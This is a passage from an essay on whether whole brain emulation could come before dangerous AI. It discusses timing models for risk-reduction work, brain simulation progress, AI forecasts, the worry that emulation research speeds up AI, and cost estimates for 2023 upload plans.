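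*Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) describes three kinds of technology that people might want to speed up. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less dangerous, defensive technologies protect people from its effects, and substitutes provide its benefits with less risk. Supporters of emulation usually see it as a substitute, because emulated workers could do much of what people want AI to do. Salamon's emulated researchers would serve as a safety technology. A substitute helps only if people use it instead of the dangerous technology, but a company with emulated staff would still have commercial reasons to develop AI.

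Speeding up emulation matters here if it changes which technology comes first. Suppose emulation is on course for 2060 and AI for 2040. Research that brings emulation forward to 2050 would be a major advance in neuroscience, but AI would still come first. If emulation were on course for 2045, the same ten-year gain could put it ahead of AI.

Speeding up something that both technologies need may also fail to help. Faster computers would make emulation affordable sooner, but they would also bring AI closer. Bostrom thought faster computers were probably bad on balance, because they would let developers build AI by brute force with less understanding of how it works, and would make it easier for small and careless projects to compete. Shulman therefore assumed that anyone who wanted to hurry emulation would do it through scanning or neuroscience. Salamon judged that hardware was hard to speed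 up anyway. She thought that brain imaging could benefit from automation, and that the most likely bottleneck was computational neuroscience, where more funding might make a difference. Her greatest uncertainty about the plan was whether anyone could make emulation come first.

Differential technological development also includes slowing the dangerous technology. In the example above, delaying AI by 21 years has the same effect on the order of arrival as speeding up emulation by 21 years. The arguments for emulation in these years were much more about speeding up emulation than about slowing AI.

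### When work on a danger is worth most

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asked when people should do each kind of work on a danger. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), written for the Global Priorities Project, he argued that the value of an hour of the same work can depend greatly on when someone does it.

Direct work, meaning work on the details of a particular danger, is usually worth most when the danger is close, because of what Ord called nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety long before AI arrives may have chosen the wrong approach or the wrong danger. Other people might have done the same work anyway, or later tools might have made it far easier. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done decades too early had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

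Other work gains from an early start. Correcting a movement's direction early prevents more wasted effort than correcting it late. A researcher who trains early has more years to use the training. Early recruits bring in later ones, so an hour spent building a field might produce a hundred extra hours of work afterwards. Ord thought such work might be worth ten times as much if done early rather than later.

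Ord had one more reason for starting early, which he called serial depth. Some tasks have stages that have to happen in order, like building the storeys of a skyscraper, so adding workers at the end cannot make up for a late start. He was least certain about this factor, partly because the business examples he knew seemed to involve a couple of years at most. Emulation is a much stronger example, because researchers need to develop scanning and recording methods, try them on small brains, discover why the resulting models fail, and then work up to larger brains. Even an enormous budget in the final five years could not replace decades of earlier work.

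Readers objected that Ord undervalued early direct work. They argued that a field needs some actual research to attract researchers, and that people learn things by trying to solve a problem that they would never learn by planning. Postponed work may also never happen, because movements collapse and people lose interest. Ord had already partly agreed, since he thought some early research was useful for deciding where to go next and making the subject respectable.

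His advice for AI depended on the forecasts he used. In a survey of 174 experts, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median date among leading AI researchers was 2050. That left 25 to 35 years, enough time to build the field first and do specialised research afterwards. For anyone who now expects dangerous AI within about ten years, the same principles imply starting direct work immediately.

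Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, included this dependence on dates in the argument. Nobody knows when AI will arrive. If it arrives late, many people will have had time to work on its safety, but if it arrives soon, only the people already working on safety will have been able to help. Their work is therefore especially valuable if AI arrives soon, even if that is unlikely.

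This argument assumes that research has diminishing returns. Suppose nobody knows whether a problem needs 10 researcher-years of work or 10,000. Going from 10 researcher-years to 100 then has about the same chance of solving it as going from 100 to 1,000, although the second step takes ten times as much work. The value of one extra researcher-year is therefore roughly proportional to 1/r, where r is the total work the problem will receive before the deadline.

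Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving soon (S), within 20 years, with AI arriving later (L), in the 50 years after that. His model of direct work is:

$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

Here v is the value of extra work, p is the probability of the scenario, and n is how relevant today's work would be to it. Colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates, and the medians give a ratio of 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. By these estimates, work aimed at early AI was worth about three times as much as work aimed at late AI, even though late AI was considered between four and five times as likely.

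He also built a model in which work attracts more work, so that a field that is 1% larger today stays 1% larger until the deadline. The size of the field so far, h, then replaces the last two factors:

$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{h(L)}{h(S)} = 0.22 \times 3 = 0.66$$

On these assumptions, work aimed at late AI is worth about 50% more than work aimed at early AI. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models and tentatively concluded that early scenarios were probably getting too little attention. He suspected this was partly due to fear of embarrassment, because twenty years of work preparing for an event with a 1% chance of happening will almost certainly look foolish afterwards.

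The estimates behind these results varied widely. In the direct-work model, combining the lowest answers gives a ratio of about 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. But his colleagues favoured preparing for late AI mainly because they thought it more likely, a view that has become much harder to maintain. If early and late AI are equally likely and the other medians stay the same, the ratios become 15 and 3, so preparing for early AI comes out ahead in both models.

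### A small model of priority

Cotton-Barratt's reasoning can be extended to a choice between AI risk and problems connected with emulation. The following model is deliberately simple and all its inputs are invented. It assumes that the problems would do equal damage and are equally hard to solve. The value of one extra researcher-year now is:

$$V = \frac{a \times (1-q) \times u}{R}$$

- a is the chance that people ever face the problem.
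- q is the chance that later events or discoveries make today's work useless.
- R is the total work the problem will receive before its deadline, in researcher-years.
- u is the urgency of starting now. If the work needs L years and the deadline is T years away, u is L/T. If L is greater than T, the work cannot finish in time and u is zero.

Suppose there is a 70% chance of facing dangerous AI within ten years. For emulation, suppose there is an 80% chance of surviving AI and a 40% chance that somebody then builds emulations that still pose a problem for people to solve. Multiplying the two gives about a 30% chance of facing that problem. The table compares direct work on AI with two kinds of preparation for emulation: designing technical safeguards, such as software that prevents illegal copying, and slowly building laws and institutions, which Shulman thought might take decades.

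| | AI safety | Technical safeguards for emulation | Laws and institutions for emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of facing the problem, a | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance that early work becomes useless, q | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Years needed / years available | 10/10 | 10/30 | 30/30 |
| Total work by the deadline, R | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Value of an extra researcher-year, V × 100,000 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 7.5 |

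An extra year of work on AI safety is worth almost five times as much as one on technical safeguards for emulation, even though AI safety is already a field five times as large. This is because the safeguards can wait and will probably be obsolete before anyone needs them. With these inputs, all new effort should go to AI safety until the total work on it has grown from 10,000 to 49,000 researcher-years.

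Extra work on laws and institutions is worth more at first than extra work on AI safety, but it should not get all the money, because each new recruit to a small field lowers the value of the next. Extra work in the two fields becomes equally valuable when work on laws and institutions reaches about 3,060 researcher-years, so roughly the first 1,060 extra researcher-years should go there. After that, laws and institutions should receive about 23% of any further growth and AI safety the rest.

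Even this share depends on a guess that early laws have a one-half chance of becoming useless. If the chance is above two thirds, AI is ahead again. Someone who expects AGI to transform politics within ten years may well choose a figure that high.

The insurance argument does much worse in this model because it works only if emulation arrives before dangerous AI. The deadline is therefore the arrival of AI, which is ten years away in this example, while emulation needs perhaps 25 years. The urgency factor is zero, and more money would help only if it shortened the 25 years to ten. Uncertainty about the dates gives emulation work a little value. Suppose there is a 10% chance that dangerous AI takes 30 years, that early work has a 50% chance of becoming useless, and that 500 people work on emulation throughout. An extra researcher-year on emulation is then worth about one eighteenth of a researcher-year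 on AI safety, before accounting for the fact that emulation would remove only part of the risk from AI. Delaying AI would change the result far more than hiring more neuroscientists, because it would give emulation more time to arrive first.

The model is crude. An extra year of delay does not suddenly make unfinished work worthless, and partial results often have other uses. Two dangers are also rarely equal in size. If one would do three times as much damage as the other, its value should be multiplied by three, which would reverse the ranking in the last two comparisons of AI with laws and institutions.

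### When "the nearer danger first" is good advice

The slogan is strongest when the nearer danger could cause extinction. Laws for emulated people would help nobody if humanity had already died out, so part of the value of reducing the nearer risk is that later work can still matter. The slogan is also good advice when work on the later problem can wait without much loss. Most technical planning for a society of emulations can wait, because planners will know far more once someone has emulated a mouse.

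Nearness alone is a poor guide, however. Another person may do more good working on a neglected problem thirty years away than on one ten years away that already has everyone who can usefully work on it. Humanity might also be able to recover from the nearer danger. And some dangers have no particular date. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the risk from asteroids is spread roughly evenly over time, so it makes little sense to ask whether it comes before or after AI. The overview recommends a portfolio of work aimed at different periods.

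The slogan fails most clearly when preparation takes as long as the time available. If preparation requires thirty years of institution-building, people who wait until they have dealt with AI will start ten years late. The slogan also fails when decisions made during the nearer crisis permanently settle the later problem. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes problems that people can leave to a safe superintelligence from those they can't. Scanning methods can probably wait, but the legal status of digital minds may need attention sooner if the first governments or companies to control advanced AI write rules that nobody can later change.

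## Machine learning pulls ahead of brain simulation, 2013 to 2023

The case for prioritizing emulation depended on it having a real chance of arriving first. This was reasonable to believe in the early 2010s, when forecasts for emulation and AI overlapped and the EU was about to spend heavily on simulating brains. By 2023 it was much harder to believe, because brain simulation had progressed slowly and several forecasters expected AI sooner than before. Some people who feared AI also thought that emulation research might bring the danger closer.

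### What the large brain projects built

The Blue Brain Project began in Switzerland in 2005, aiming to build a digital rodent brain. In 2009 its founder, Henry Markram, said that a detailed model of the human brain was possible within ten years. The EU's Human Brain Project, which had related goals, started in 2013 with a budget that Schons puts at roughly €1 billion over a decade. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's direction and management.

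Schons judges that the work produced useful tools and data, but that several of the original goals proved harder than expected. Blue Brain published models of parts of the rat brain, including one with 4.2 million neurons. If a rat has about three times as many neurons as a mouse, that model has roughly 2% of the neurons in a rat's brain.

The lack of data on how neurons connect was a bigger shortcoming of these simulations than their size. Even by 2025, the largest piece of rodent brain anyone had imaged finely enough to trace its connections was about one cubic millimetre, roughly 1/500 of a whole mouse brain. Modellers had to fill in the rest with assumptions. For example, a 2020 model of 52,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex took its connections from many separate experiments, and its builders then adjusted them until the simulated neurons fired much as real ones do. Researchers can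 use such a model to test ideas about how the cortex works, but it does not copy the brain of any particular mouse.

### Why a mapped worm still had no emulation

The roundworm *C. elegans* seemed to offer a way round this problem, because biologists had already mapped its 300 or so neurons. In the 2010s a project called OpenWorm combined the map with a simulated body and models of ion channels, the pores that let electric current in and out of a neuron. A later Chinese model, BAAIWorm, can reproduce basic crawling and added feedback, so that the simulated neurons move the body and the body's movements affect the neurons. Schons calls both models remarkable for their small budgets, but says their behaviour is limited and often inaccurate. Unlike a real worm, BAAIWorm cannot learn to associate a smell with an experience, because its connections never change.

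Recording the neurons does not easily supply the connection strengths that the map lacks. Suppose neuron C responds to neurons A and B according to

$$C = w_1A + w_2B$$

If neurons A and B both connect to neuron C and are always active together, a recording reveals only the sum of their connection strengths. If the sum is 3, the strengths could be 1 and 2, or they could be 5 and −2, in which case B suppresses C instead of exciting it. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to stimulate A without B. A worm has about 90,000 ordered pairs of neurons, and the effect of one neuron on another may depend on what the rest of the animal is doing.

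Neurons also send signals outside the mapped connections by releasing small molecules called neuropeptides, which drift through the tissue and act on any cell with the right receptor. Two neurons with no mapped connection can therefore influence each other, and the same circuit can behave differently when different neuropeptides are present.

No one had recorded the whole nervous system of a moving worm either. Schons puts the best coverage at about half its neurons. This makes a model hard to check, because its builder can often match the recorded half by assigning whatever activity is needed to the unrecorded half.

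The worm is in some ways an awkward test case, because few people worked on it and most of its neurons signal through gradual changes in voltage, unlike the all-or-nothing spikes common in larger animals. The failure to emulate it therefore doesn't prove that larger brains can't be emulated. But it shows that a complete wiring diagram can exist for decades without leading to an emulation, which counts against any forecast that treats scanning as most of the work.

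### AI forecasts up to 2023

Machine learning did not require a map of the brain. Developers trained larger networks on more data with more computing power, and the networks kept improving. Epoch AI's review of forecasts, cited earlier for its summary of Sandberg's model, shows how forecasters viewed this progress by early 2023. It covers five formal models and five forecasts based on judgement.

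| Forecast | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Formal models* | | | |
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | After 2100 |
| Past economic transitions | 3% | 8% | After 2100 |
| Rate of major insights | 4% | 8% | After 3000 |
| Sandberg's emulation model | 1% | 25% | 2064 |
| *Judgement* | | | |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2022 | 12% | 40% | 2059 |
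| Metaculus, a forecasting site | 29% | 63% | 2039 |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting team | 28% | 60% | 2043 |
| Ajeya Cotra, 2022 | 15% | 60% | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 2060 |

Some of these forecasts concern AI that transforms the economy, while Samotsvety's concerns a system that could pass a long, hostile test of whether it is human.

Epoch AI's staff gave most weight to the biological anchors model, which Cotra built. It uses the brain to estimate how much computation it might take to train a human-level AI. The low estimates come from the computation a brain performs in one lifetime, about 10^24 operations, and the high ones from all the computation evolution took to produce the brain, up to 10^52. The model then estimates when somebody could afford that much, given cheaper hardware, more efficient algorithms and bigger budgets. It resembles Sandberg and Bostrom's hardware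 table, except that this route to AI doesn't require anyone to find out how a brain works.

The semi-informative priors model ignores such details. It treats AI research since 1956 as a series of failed attempts, estimates from that record how likely the next attempt is to succeed, and gives only a 20% chance of success by 2100. Much of the disagreement in the table is between forecasters who extrapolate from the technology and those who rely on such base rates.

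Timelines shortened most clearly among forecasters who began to rely more on evidence about the technology itself. Cotra's own median for transformative AI moved from 2052 to 2040, partly because she had come to think that scaling up existing methods was more likely to work, and partly because she lowered the bar for what counts as transformative. Samotsvety's timelines shortened significantly within months, and Epoch AI names a shift away from base rates as a large factor. Epoch AI also thinks most judgement-based forecasts drew on recent progress in machine learning and on trends in the resources going into it.

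The survey of AI researchers is weaker evidence of a change. Its median estimate of 2059 is later than the 2040 estimate from 174 experts in the survey Toby Ord used, but the two surveys had different respondents and questions. Only 17% of the researchers invited in 2022 replied.

Sandberg's median for emulation was still 2064, which now fell more than twenty years after Cotra's date for AI. Epoch AI gave the emulation model only 3% of the weight among the formal models. It suggested treating the model as something like an upper bound on when AI would arrive if other methods failed. It also noted that businesses would have less reason to develop emulation once they had capable AI from another source.

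### The argument that emulation research feeds AI

Emulation research could also affect AI before it produces an emulation, even if it never does. A faithful copy of a person must reproduce nearly everything that matters about the brain, while a brain-inspired AI might need only a few of the brain's learning methods. Researchers will probably discover those methods before they can build an emulation. If they publish them, AI developers can use them immediately, without copying human memories or motives.

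In 2017, Eth compared three routes to AGI: designing it from scratch, borrowing principles from the brain, and emulating a particular brain. Like Bostrom, he thought the second was the most dangerous. A system loosely based on the brain would be messier than one built from scratch, so it would be harder for engineers to give it the values they chose, and it would still lack the compassion a copied person might have. In his diagram, safety falls as AI becomes more like a brain and rises steeply only near a faithful copy. He therefore supported speeding up emulation only if this didn't also make brain-inspired AI more likely to come first.

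Eth's candidate was nanoscale probes that could record inside living brain tissue. He thought emulation was unlikely without them, because it needs details of what happens at single connections, while brain-inspired AI depends more on general concepts. But his diagram of the route to brain-inspired AI includes the same probes, since they would also help neuroscientists discover how circuits compute. The probes would favour emulation only if the details were much harder to get than the concepts, and in that case neuroscientists would probably get the concepts first anyway.

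Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, gives a more general reason why understanding should come before emulation. Nobody can measure and simulate every molecule, so researchers have to decide which details matter, and he argues that this requires an idea of what each part of the brain is for and what algorithm it might use. He compares simulating every detail of the brain to simulating a computer chip transistor by transistor, which is so slow that a fast modern computer could not run the 1972 game *Pong* in real time that way. Once researchers understand the algorithms, they can write them directly as AI.

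Byrnes also explains why AI might stay ahead even if a complete human connectome were available. AI developers can replace any part of the brain they do not understand with a working artificial substitute. People building an emulation cannot do this freely, because the substitute might not preserve the person. The natural way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip might also differ from the way neurons run them, in which case emulation builders would have to translate a lifetime of memories into a new format.

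*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this to argue against the research itself. The post argues that a true human emulation would be very helpful against AI and probably worth its risks, but that the partial emulations developed before it would be harmful. It defines "partial brain emulation" as any software that captures some of what makes human brains powerful, even if it cannot speak or think. A very accurate long-term model of a single neuron could qualify. In the post's view, solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be great, but solving between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad.

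An example with invented numbers shows how demanding this is. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of producing something AI developers can use and a 2% chance of finishing an emulation in time. If finishing in time raised humanity's chance of survival by 20 percentage points, the expected benefit would be 0.4 points. The project would do more harm than good if the usable results lowered the chance of survival by more than 0.8 points.

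Emulation researchers might hope to avoid this by using machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge, training the unknown parts of the model until the whole model behaved properly. According to the post, this would make the model more capable but not much more human. It might act like a person for 30 seconds, then drift into alien behavior as its artificial learning rules took effect. The technique would also show AI developers how to turn incomplete brain data into a working system. Secrecy is not an easy solution either, because emulation needs a large project over many years, and the methods for copying a whole brain would also let somebody copy a small piece of cortex and train it.

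One reader objected that AI companies are improving their systems quickly without emulation research, so a few leaked ideas would hardly matter. The author replied that plans to use emulations against AI assume emulations will have important abilities that AI lacks, so the research has to put those abilities into software, where AI developers can take them. This argument is strong against anyone who wants emulations to outthink AI, but weaker against someone who wants them mainly because people could trust them.

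### Is brain mapping an exception?

Byrnes agreed with the post about projects that aim at a full emulation, but he had argued since 2023 that mapping the brain's connections was different. He divides the brain roughly in two. The cortex and some other regions run large learning algorithms, which he thinks are the key to human intelligence and the dangerous part to discover. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain the innate drives, including the social instincts behind compassion and friendship. He wants researchers to understand the drives first, so that anyone who later builds a brain-like AI knows how to make it care about people.

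A connectome should help much more with understanding the drives than with understanding how the cortex learns. A connectome of the cortex mostly records what one brain has already learned, which reveals little about how it learned it. Neuroscientists have also already studied small pieces of cortex in great detail. The drives, according to Byrnes, depend on a few thousand unusual groups of neurons, each with its own job. Researchers carefully describe about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, describing 3,000 groups would take 300 years.

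The post's author partly accepted this and doubted that a connectome alone would produce an emulation, but still expected that publishing one would make partial emulations significantly easier. The author also distrusted arguments for accepting a small acceleration of AI in return for a larger gain in safety, because AI safety researchers had often made that trade and, in the author's view, it had gone badly. Byrnes thought this history justified suspicion, but that people still had to judge each proposal separately.

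Byrnes has the better argument about scanning, because learning rules are hard to infer from a map of fixed connections. But his argument does not extend to functionalization, the other half of emulation, which produces those rules if it succeeds. Without them, researchers can build only an emulation that cannot learn. A funder who accepts his reasoning could pay for maps of the hypothalamus but not for research on how the cortex learns, and so give up most of the hope of an early emulation.

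### How much has AI taken from neuroscience?

If knowledge of the brain readily speeds up AI, it should have contributed visibly to AI over the past decade. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* finds very little sign that it did. Artificial neural networks were originally inspired by biology, but recent improvements came from things like better optimisation methods, data selection and use of computing power.

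Even the famous examples of machine learning borrowing from neuroscience are doubtful. Temporal-difference learning, which lets a system improve its predictions step by step as events unfold, came from behavioural psychology and mathematics, nearly a decade before neuroscientists found a matching signal in the brain's dopamine system in 1997. The convolutional network, which made computers much better at recognising images, is the strongest example, but it applies identical connection strengths at every position in an image, which real neurons are not known to do.

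The post's author accepts this history but explains it differently. In the author's view, neuroscience has been too difficult and has made too little progress to offer AI developers much, but a project close to emulating a person would offer far more. This is a fair reply, since how little developers gained from poor data doesn't show how useful good data would be. It also means that the past gives little support to the fear, which has to rest on the argument alone.

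Some investors do expect good data to be very valuable. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that the startup raised $500 million for AI modelled on the brain and employs neuroscientists to look for the basic algorithm of thought. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) promises over $1 billion in the coming decade for brain-inspired AGI at the Astera Institute, a research organisation he co-founded. Advocates of emulation have used a similar hope to promote their own work. Carboncopies, which supports emulation, argues that AGI may need insights from the human brain, which is very close to what the critics fear.

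These investments in machine learning make it more plausible that AI developers would use anything emulation research discovered. They also make emulation research a less important source of danger, because well-funded teams are already looking for the same algorithms. Emulation research receives perhaps a few tens of millions of dollars a year.

### The estimate of one day

The same memo, by the LessWrong user djbinder, estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would make AGI arrive about a day sooner. The estimate is in an appendix, and djbinder says that the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices.

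The calculation assumes that neuroscience contributes a certain share of AI progress, and that emulation research contributes to neuroscience in proportion to its cost. If AGI is T years away, F is the share of AI progress due to neuroscience, and N is yearly spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience, then:

$$\text{days gained} = 365 \times T \times F \times \frac{\$100\text{ million}}{T \times N}$$

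The length of the wait, T, cancels out because a longer wait leaves more AI progress for neuroscience to influence but also makes $100 million a smaller share of the neuroscience funded in that time.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI progress due to neuroscience | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of yearly neuroscience spending | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Days gained | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |

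The memo labels the last line as days "per year of AI timeline", which would make the central figure eight days if AGI were ten years away. This label contradicts the memo's explanation that T cancels. The 0.8 days is the total effect of spending $100 million once, and eight days would be the effect of spending it every year for ten years.

The 3% combines several rough guesses. Counting major innovations gives neuroscience a generous 20% of the credit for progress over the whole history of AI, about 5% over the past 15 years and almost nothing over the past five. Another approach is to compare budgets. The world spends $100–200 billion a year on AI research and $2–4 billion, or about 2% as much, on neuroscience that concerns computation. If neuroscience contributed much more than its share of spending, AI companies would be underinvesting in it. They may well be, since companies often neglect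 basic research that could take decades to pay off.

The spending figure is also uncertain, but it matters less. The memo uses $1–2 billion a year here, though elsewhere it gives $0.5 billion for all basic neuroscience and says Claude thought $2–4 billion more reasonable. With $0.5 billion, the central answer rises to about two days, and with $3 billion it falls to less than half a day.

The memo's weakest assumption is that a dollar of emulation research affects AI as much as an average dollar of neuroscience. Critics fear emulation research because, unlike most neuroscience, it aims at the brain's learning rules. Also, most projects would not speed up AI at all, but one might make a discovery that brings AGI forward by years. The memo allows for a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience produces a breakthrough worth five years of AI progress. That averages out to 10% of AI progress, which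 matches the memo's high estimate of neuroscience's share. But the memo still credits the $100 million with only a proportional part of that share.

Someone who thinks a $100 million project has a 1% chance of producing such a breakthrough should expect it to bring AGI forward by 18 days. At 20%, the expected shift is a full year. The one-day figure is also for a small programme, while Schons expects a first human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars. Scaling the central estimate in proportion to spending gives about 11 weeks for $10 billion. A programme large enough to come close to success, which is the post's main concern, could therefore do noticeably more harm than one would expect from the one-day figure.

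How much emulation research matters depends mainly on how AI develops without it. In 2023 Byrnes expected language models to stop improving before they reached superhuman AGI, which would leave brain-like learning algorithms as the likely next step. The post estimates that AGI is more likely than not to be over twenty years away. On either view, a discovery about learning in the cortex could remove an obstacle to AGI. The memo predicts that AGI will probably arrive within five to ten years, through methods that owe almost nothing to the brain. In that case emulation research would come too late to do much harm, and too late to do much good unless someone found a way to speed it up enormously.

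## Plans to finish emulation before dangerous AI, 2023 and 2024

Once forecasters began to expect AGI within a decade or two, some researchers asked how soon a serious effort could achieve emulation, although the obvious response was to stop treating it as a remedy for AI risk. The older forecasts were of little help with this question. In Sandberg's model, for instance, serious work on scanning could begin at any point in the following thirty years, so the model gave no estimate for a crash programme that started immediately.

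These researchers had some reason for hope, because the machine learning progress that had shortened AI forecasts had also helped brain mapping. From about 2017, neural networks did much of the slow work of turning raw images into maps of neurons. Emulation also looked attractive compared with the alternatives. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a written discussion on the forum LessWrong, presents it as a "third way" alongside the usual choices of slowing AI down or making safety researchers more productive. Emulation would instead run the researchers themselves faster. OpenAI was planning at the time to automate safety research with AI models, and an emulated human might be easier to trust with that job than a language model.

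### The May 2023 workshop

About thirty researchers met near Oxford in May 2023 for Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), which Sandberg co-chaired. Foresight Institute is an American non-profit that supports technologies too new for most funders. Its report lists three conditions for the strategy to work:

- AGI must not be only a very few years away.
- A concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation significantly.
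- The speed-up must not bring other serious risks or ethical problems.

Whether emulation can be sped up enough depends on how long remains before AGI. A plan that takes twelve years might work if AGI is fifteen years away, but it fails if AGI is ten years away. The workshop participants disagreed about how long they had, though more of them were coming to think AGI might arrive soon. In *Alignment Perspectives*, Thiergart (2023) told the workshop that she had cut her forecast for dangerous AI from ten years to five. She thought emulation might help, but she expected regulation and moral objections to slow it down. She also wanted researchers to keep sensitive findings confidential.

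McIntyre (2023), in the talk *AGI Risks & WBE Opportunities*, argued that a human upload was possible within five years. McIntyre, who had founded the brain-preservation company Nectome, estimated that scanning every connection in a human brain would take a year and cost less than $100 million. The rest of the argument relied on transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Transformers had learned the structure of language from text without anyone programming the rules of grammar, so perhaps they could learn from scans how a brain's structure determines its behaviour.

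McIntyre wanted to practise on simpler brains first, using software that automatically corrects every earlier stage based on errors in the final result. To let the emulation learn, McIntyre suggested giving it a transformer with an unlimited context window, so that it could consult everything it had experienced since it started running. Memories formed after the upload would then work differently from those formed before it.

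This would meet even Thiergart's new deadline, but all of the functionalization would depend on a method that had not yet reproduced a worm. The price of the scan also looks very low. Six months later, another speaker from the same workshop estimated that the microscopes alone would cost more than a thousand times as much.

### Dalrymple's plan

That speaker was David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, who had earlier led a project to study the nervous system of *C. elegans*. *Rethinking Uploading Given 10-Year AI Timelines* (Dalrymple, 2023) rejected some popular methods, including electron microscopy with the usual stains, which colour the fats in cell membranes. Dalrymple later defended his plan and worked out its costs in the LessWrong discussion with Sandberg, Thiergart and the organiser.

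The plan begins with Dalrymple's argument that a scan could leave out most of a cell's contents, such as its DNA, but not its membranes and connections. People can react in a fraction of a second, so single neurons must respond faster still. In that time, chemicals can drift across the tiny gap between two neurons but not much further. The rest of a fast response must therefore be electrical, and in brain tissue a voltage can exist only across a membrane.

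Many people conclude from this that a scan needs to show only the shapes of neurons and how they connect. Dalrymple disagreed, because membranes contain many kinds of protein. Some turn chemical signals into electrical ones, and others strengthen a signal or make it die away. He guessed that at least dozens of these proteins behave differently enough to matter, so the scan must also show how densely each kind covers each part of a neuron. His plan has roughly these steps:

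1. Grow organoids, which are tiny clumps of human brain cells, and film the activity of their neurons under a microscope. Slices of human brain tissue can serve as a further test.
2. Preserve the same tissue, cut it up, swell it with expansion microscopy, label its membrane proteins with fluorescent dyes and scan it.
3. Train a machine-learning system to predict the filmed activity from the scan.
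4. Preserve and slice a human brain, and have a huge number of automated microscopes scan the slices in the same way.
5. Use the trained system to turn the human scan into equations, and run them.

Organoids could let researchers learn the rules of neural activity on small samples, then apply them to a brain they had only scanned. Nobody can record every neuron in a living human brain, but a microscope can image every neuron in an organoid thin enough to be transparent.

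### The price of the microscopes

When the organiser asked him to multiply out the cost, Dalrymple began with the volume of the human brain and spinal cord, about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Expansion makes the tissue eleven times larger in each direction, and one light-sheet microscope, which illuminates the tissue one thin layer at a time, covers 10^4 cubic microns a second, or 10^-14 cubic metres. If the scan has to finish in ten years, the sum is:

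$$\text{volume} = 1{,}400\ \text{cm}^3 \times 11^3 \approx 1.9\ \text{m}^3$$

$$\text{imaging time} = \frac{1.9\ \text{m}^3}{10^{-14}\ \text{m}^3/\text{s}} = 1.9 \times 10^{14}\ \text{microscope-seconds}$$

$$\text{microscopes} = \frac{1.9 \times 10^{14}\ \text{s}}{3.2 \times 10^{8}\ \text{s}} \approx 600{,}000$$

$$\text{cost} = 600{,}000 \times \$200{,}000 = \$120\ \text{billion}$$

This leaves out research and the cost of running the project. At one microscope per square metre, the machines would fill a floor about 780 metres on each side, roughly the size of Tesla's battery factory in Nevada.

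Most of the cost comes from the expansion, because the volume to be imaged grows with the cube of the enlargement. Fourfold expansion would multiply the volume by 64 instead of 1,331, and fewer than 30,000 microscopes could then do the imaging for about $6 billion. But the images would show much less detail.

Mass production would also lower the price. If every doubling of output cuts the price by 20%, as one speaker suggested, the 600,000th microscope costs 1.4% as much as the first. Applying that percentage to the $200,000 price overstates the savings, because factories already make light-sheet microscopes and $200,000 is not the price of the first one. Suppose manufacturers had already built 1,000 by the time the price reached $200,000. At the same rate of decline, the last microscope would cost about $25,000 and all 600,000 would cost about $22 billion.

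X-rays offer a bigger saving. A synchrotron is a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, which penetrate deep enough to image a thick block of tissue without thin slicing. Dalrymple started from a current rate of 600 seconds per cubic millimetre and assumed that research could make imaging ten times faster. He calculated that the expanded brain would then take about 3,000 years to image on a single beamline, the part of a synchrotron where experiments take place. Finishing in ten years would require 300 beamlines at $10 million each, or $3 billion. His inputs give about 3,500 years, though, which raises the cost to $3.5 billion. Without the assumed speed-up, it would be about $35 billion.

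Logan Collins, who had proposed the X-ray method at the workshop, thought one dedicated beamline could image a human brain in about a year. He had assumed fourfold expansion, which explains a factor of about 20 of the gap between the two estimates. The remaining factor of about 150 depends on how far engineers can improve the equipment, and Dalrymple suspected that Collins was combining too many hoped-for improvements. In a comment on the discussion, Collins replied that he now also had estimates for elevenfold expansion.

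X-rays can distinguish very few labels, so they cannot show dozens of proteins. The cheap route works only if researchers can predict the proteins from what X-rays do show, such as the shape of a neuron and the size of its connections, and nobody has tested whether they can. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has proposed something similar, that the brain has a few hundred types of neuron and that shape alone reveals the type. Dalrymple doubted it, because he thought that much of a person's memory lies in the density of proteins at individual connections, though he did think the size of each connection might be enough. To find out, researchers would first have to label the proteins in samples from every region of the brain, so the X-ray route does not avoid the hardest chemistry.

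### The proteins, the supporting cells and the missing memories

Dalrymple estimated about a 70% chance that membrane proteins would be a blocker. He proposed two workarounds. Technicians could apply one set of dyes, wash it out and apply the next, if the tissue survives repeated washing. Or chemists could join several dyes into a single molecule whose combination of colours works like a barcode, although he said chemistry was his weakness and he could not judge how plausible this was.

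Schons describes a more recent advance, protein barcodes developed by the research organisation E11 Bio, which give each neuron its own colour. The barcodes make a neuron much easier to follow from slice to slice, but they do not show which proteins sit in its membrane.

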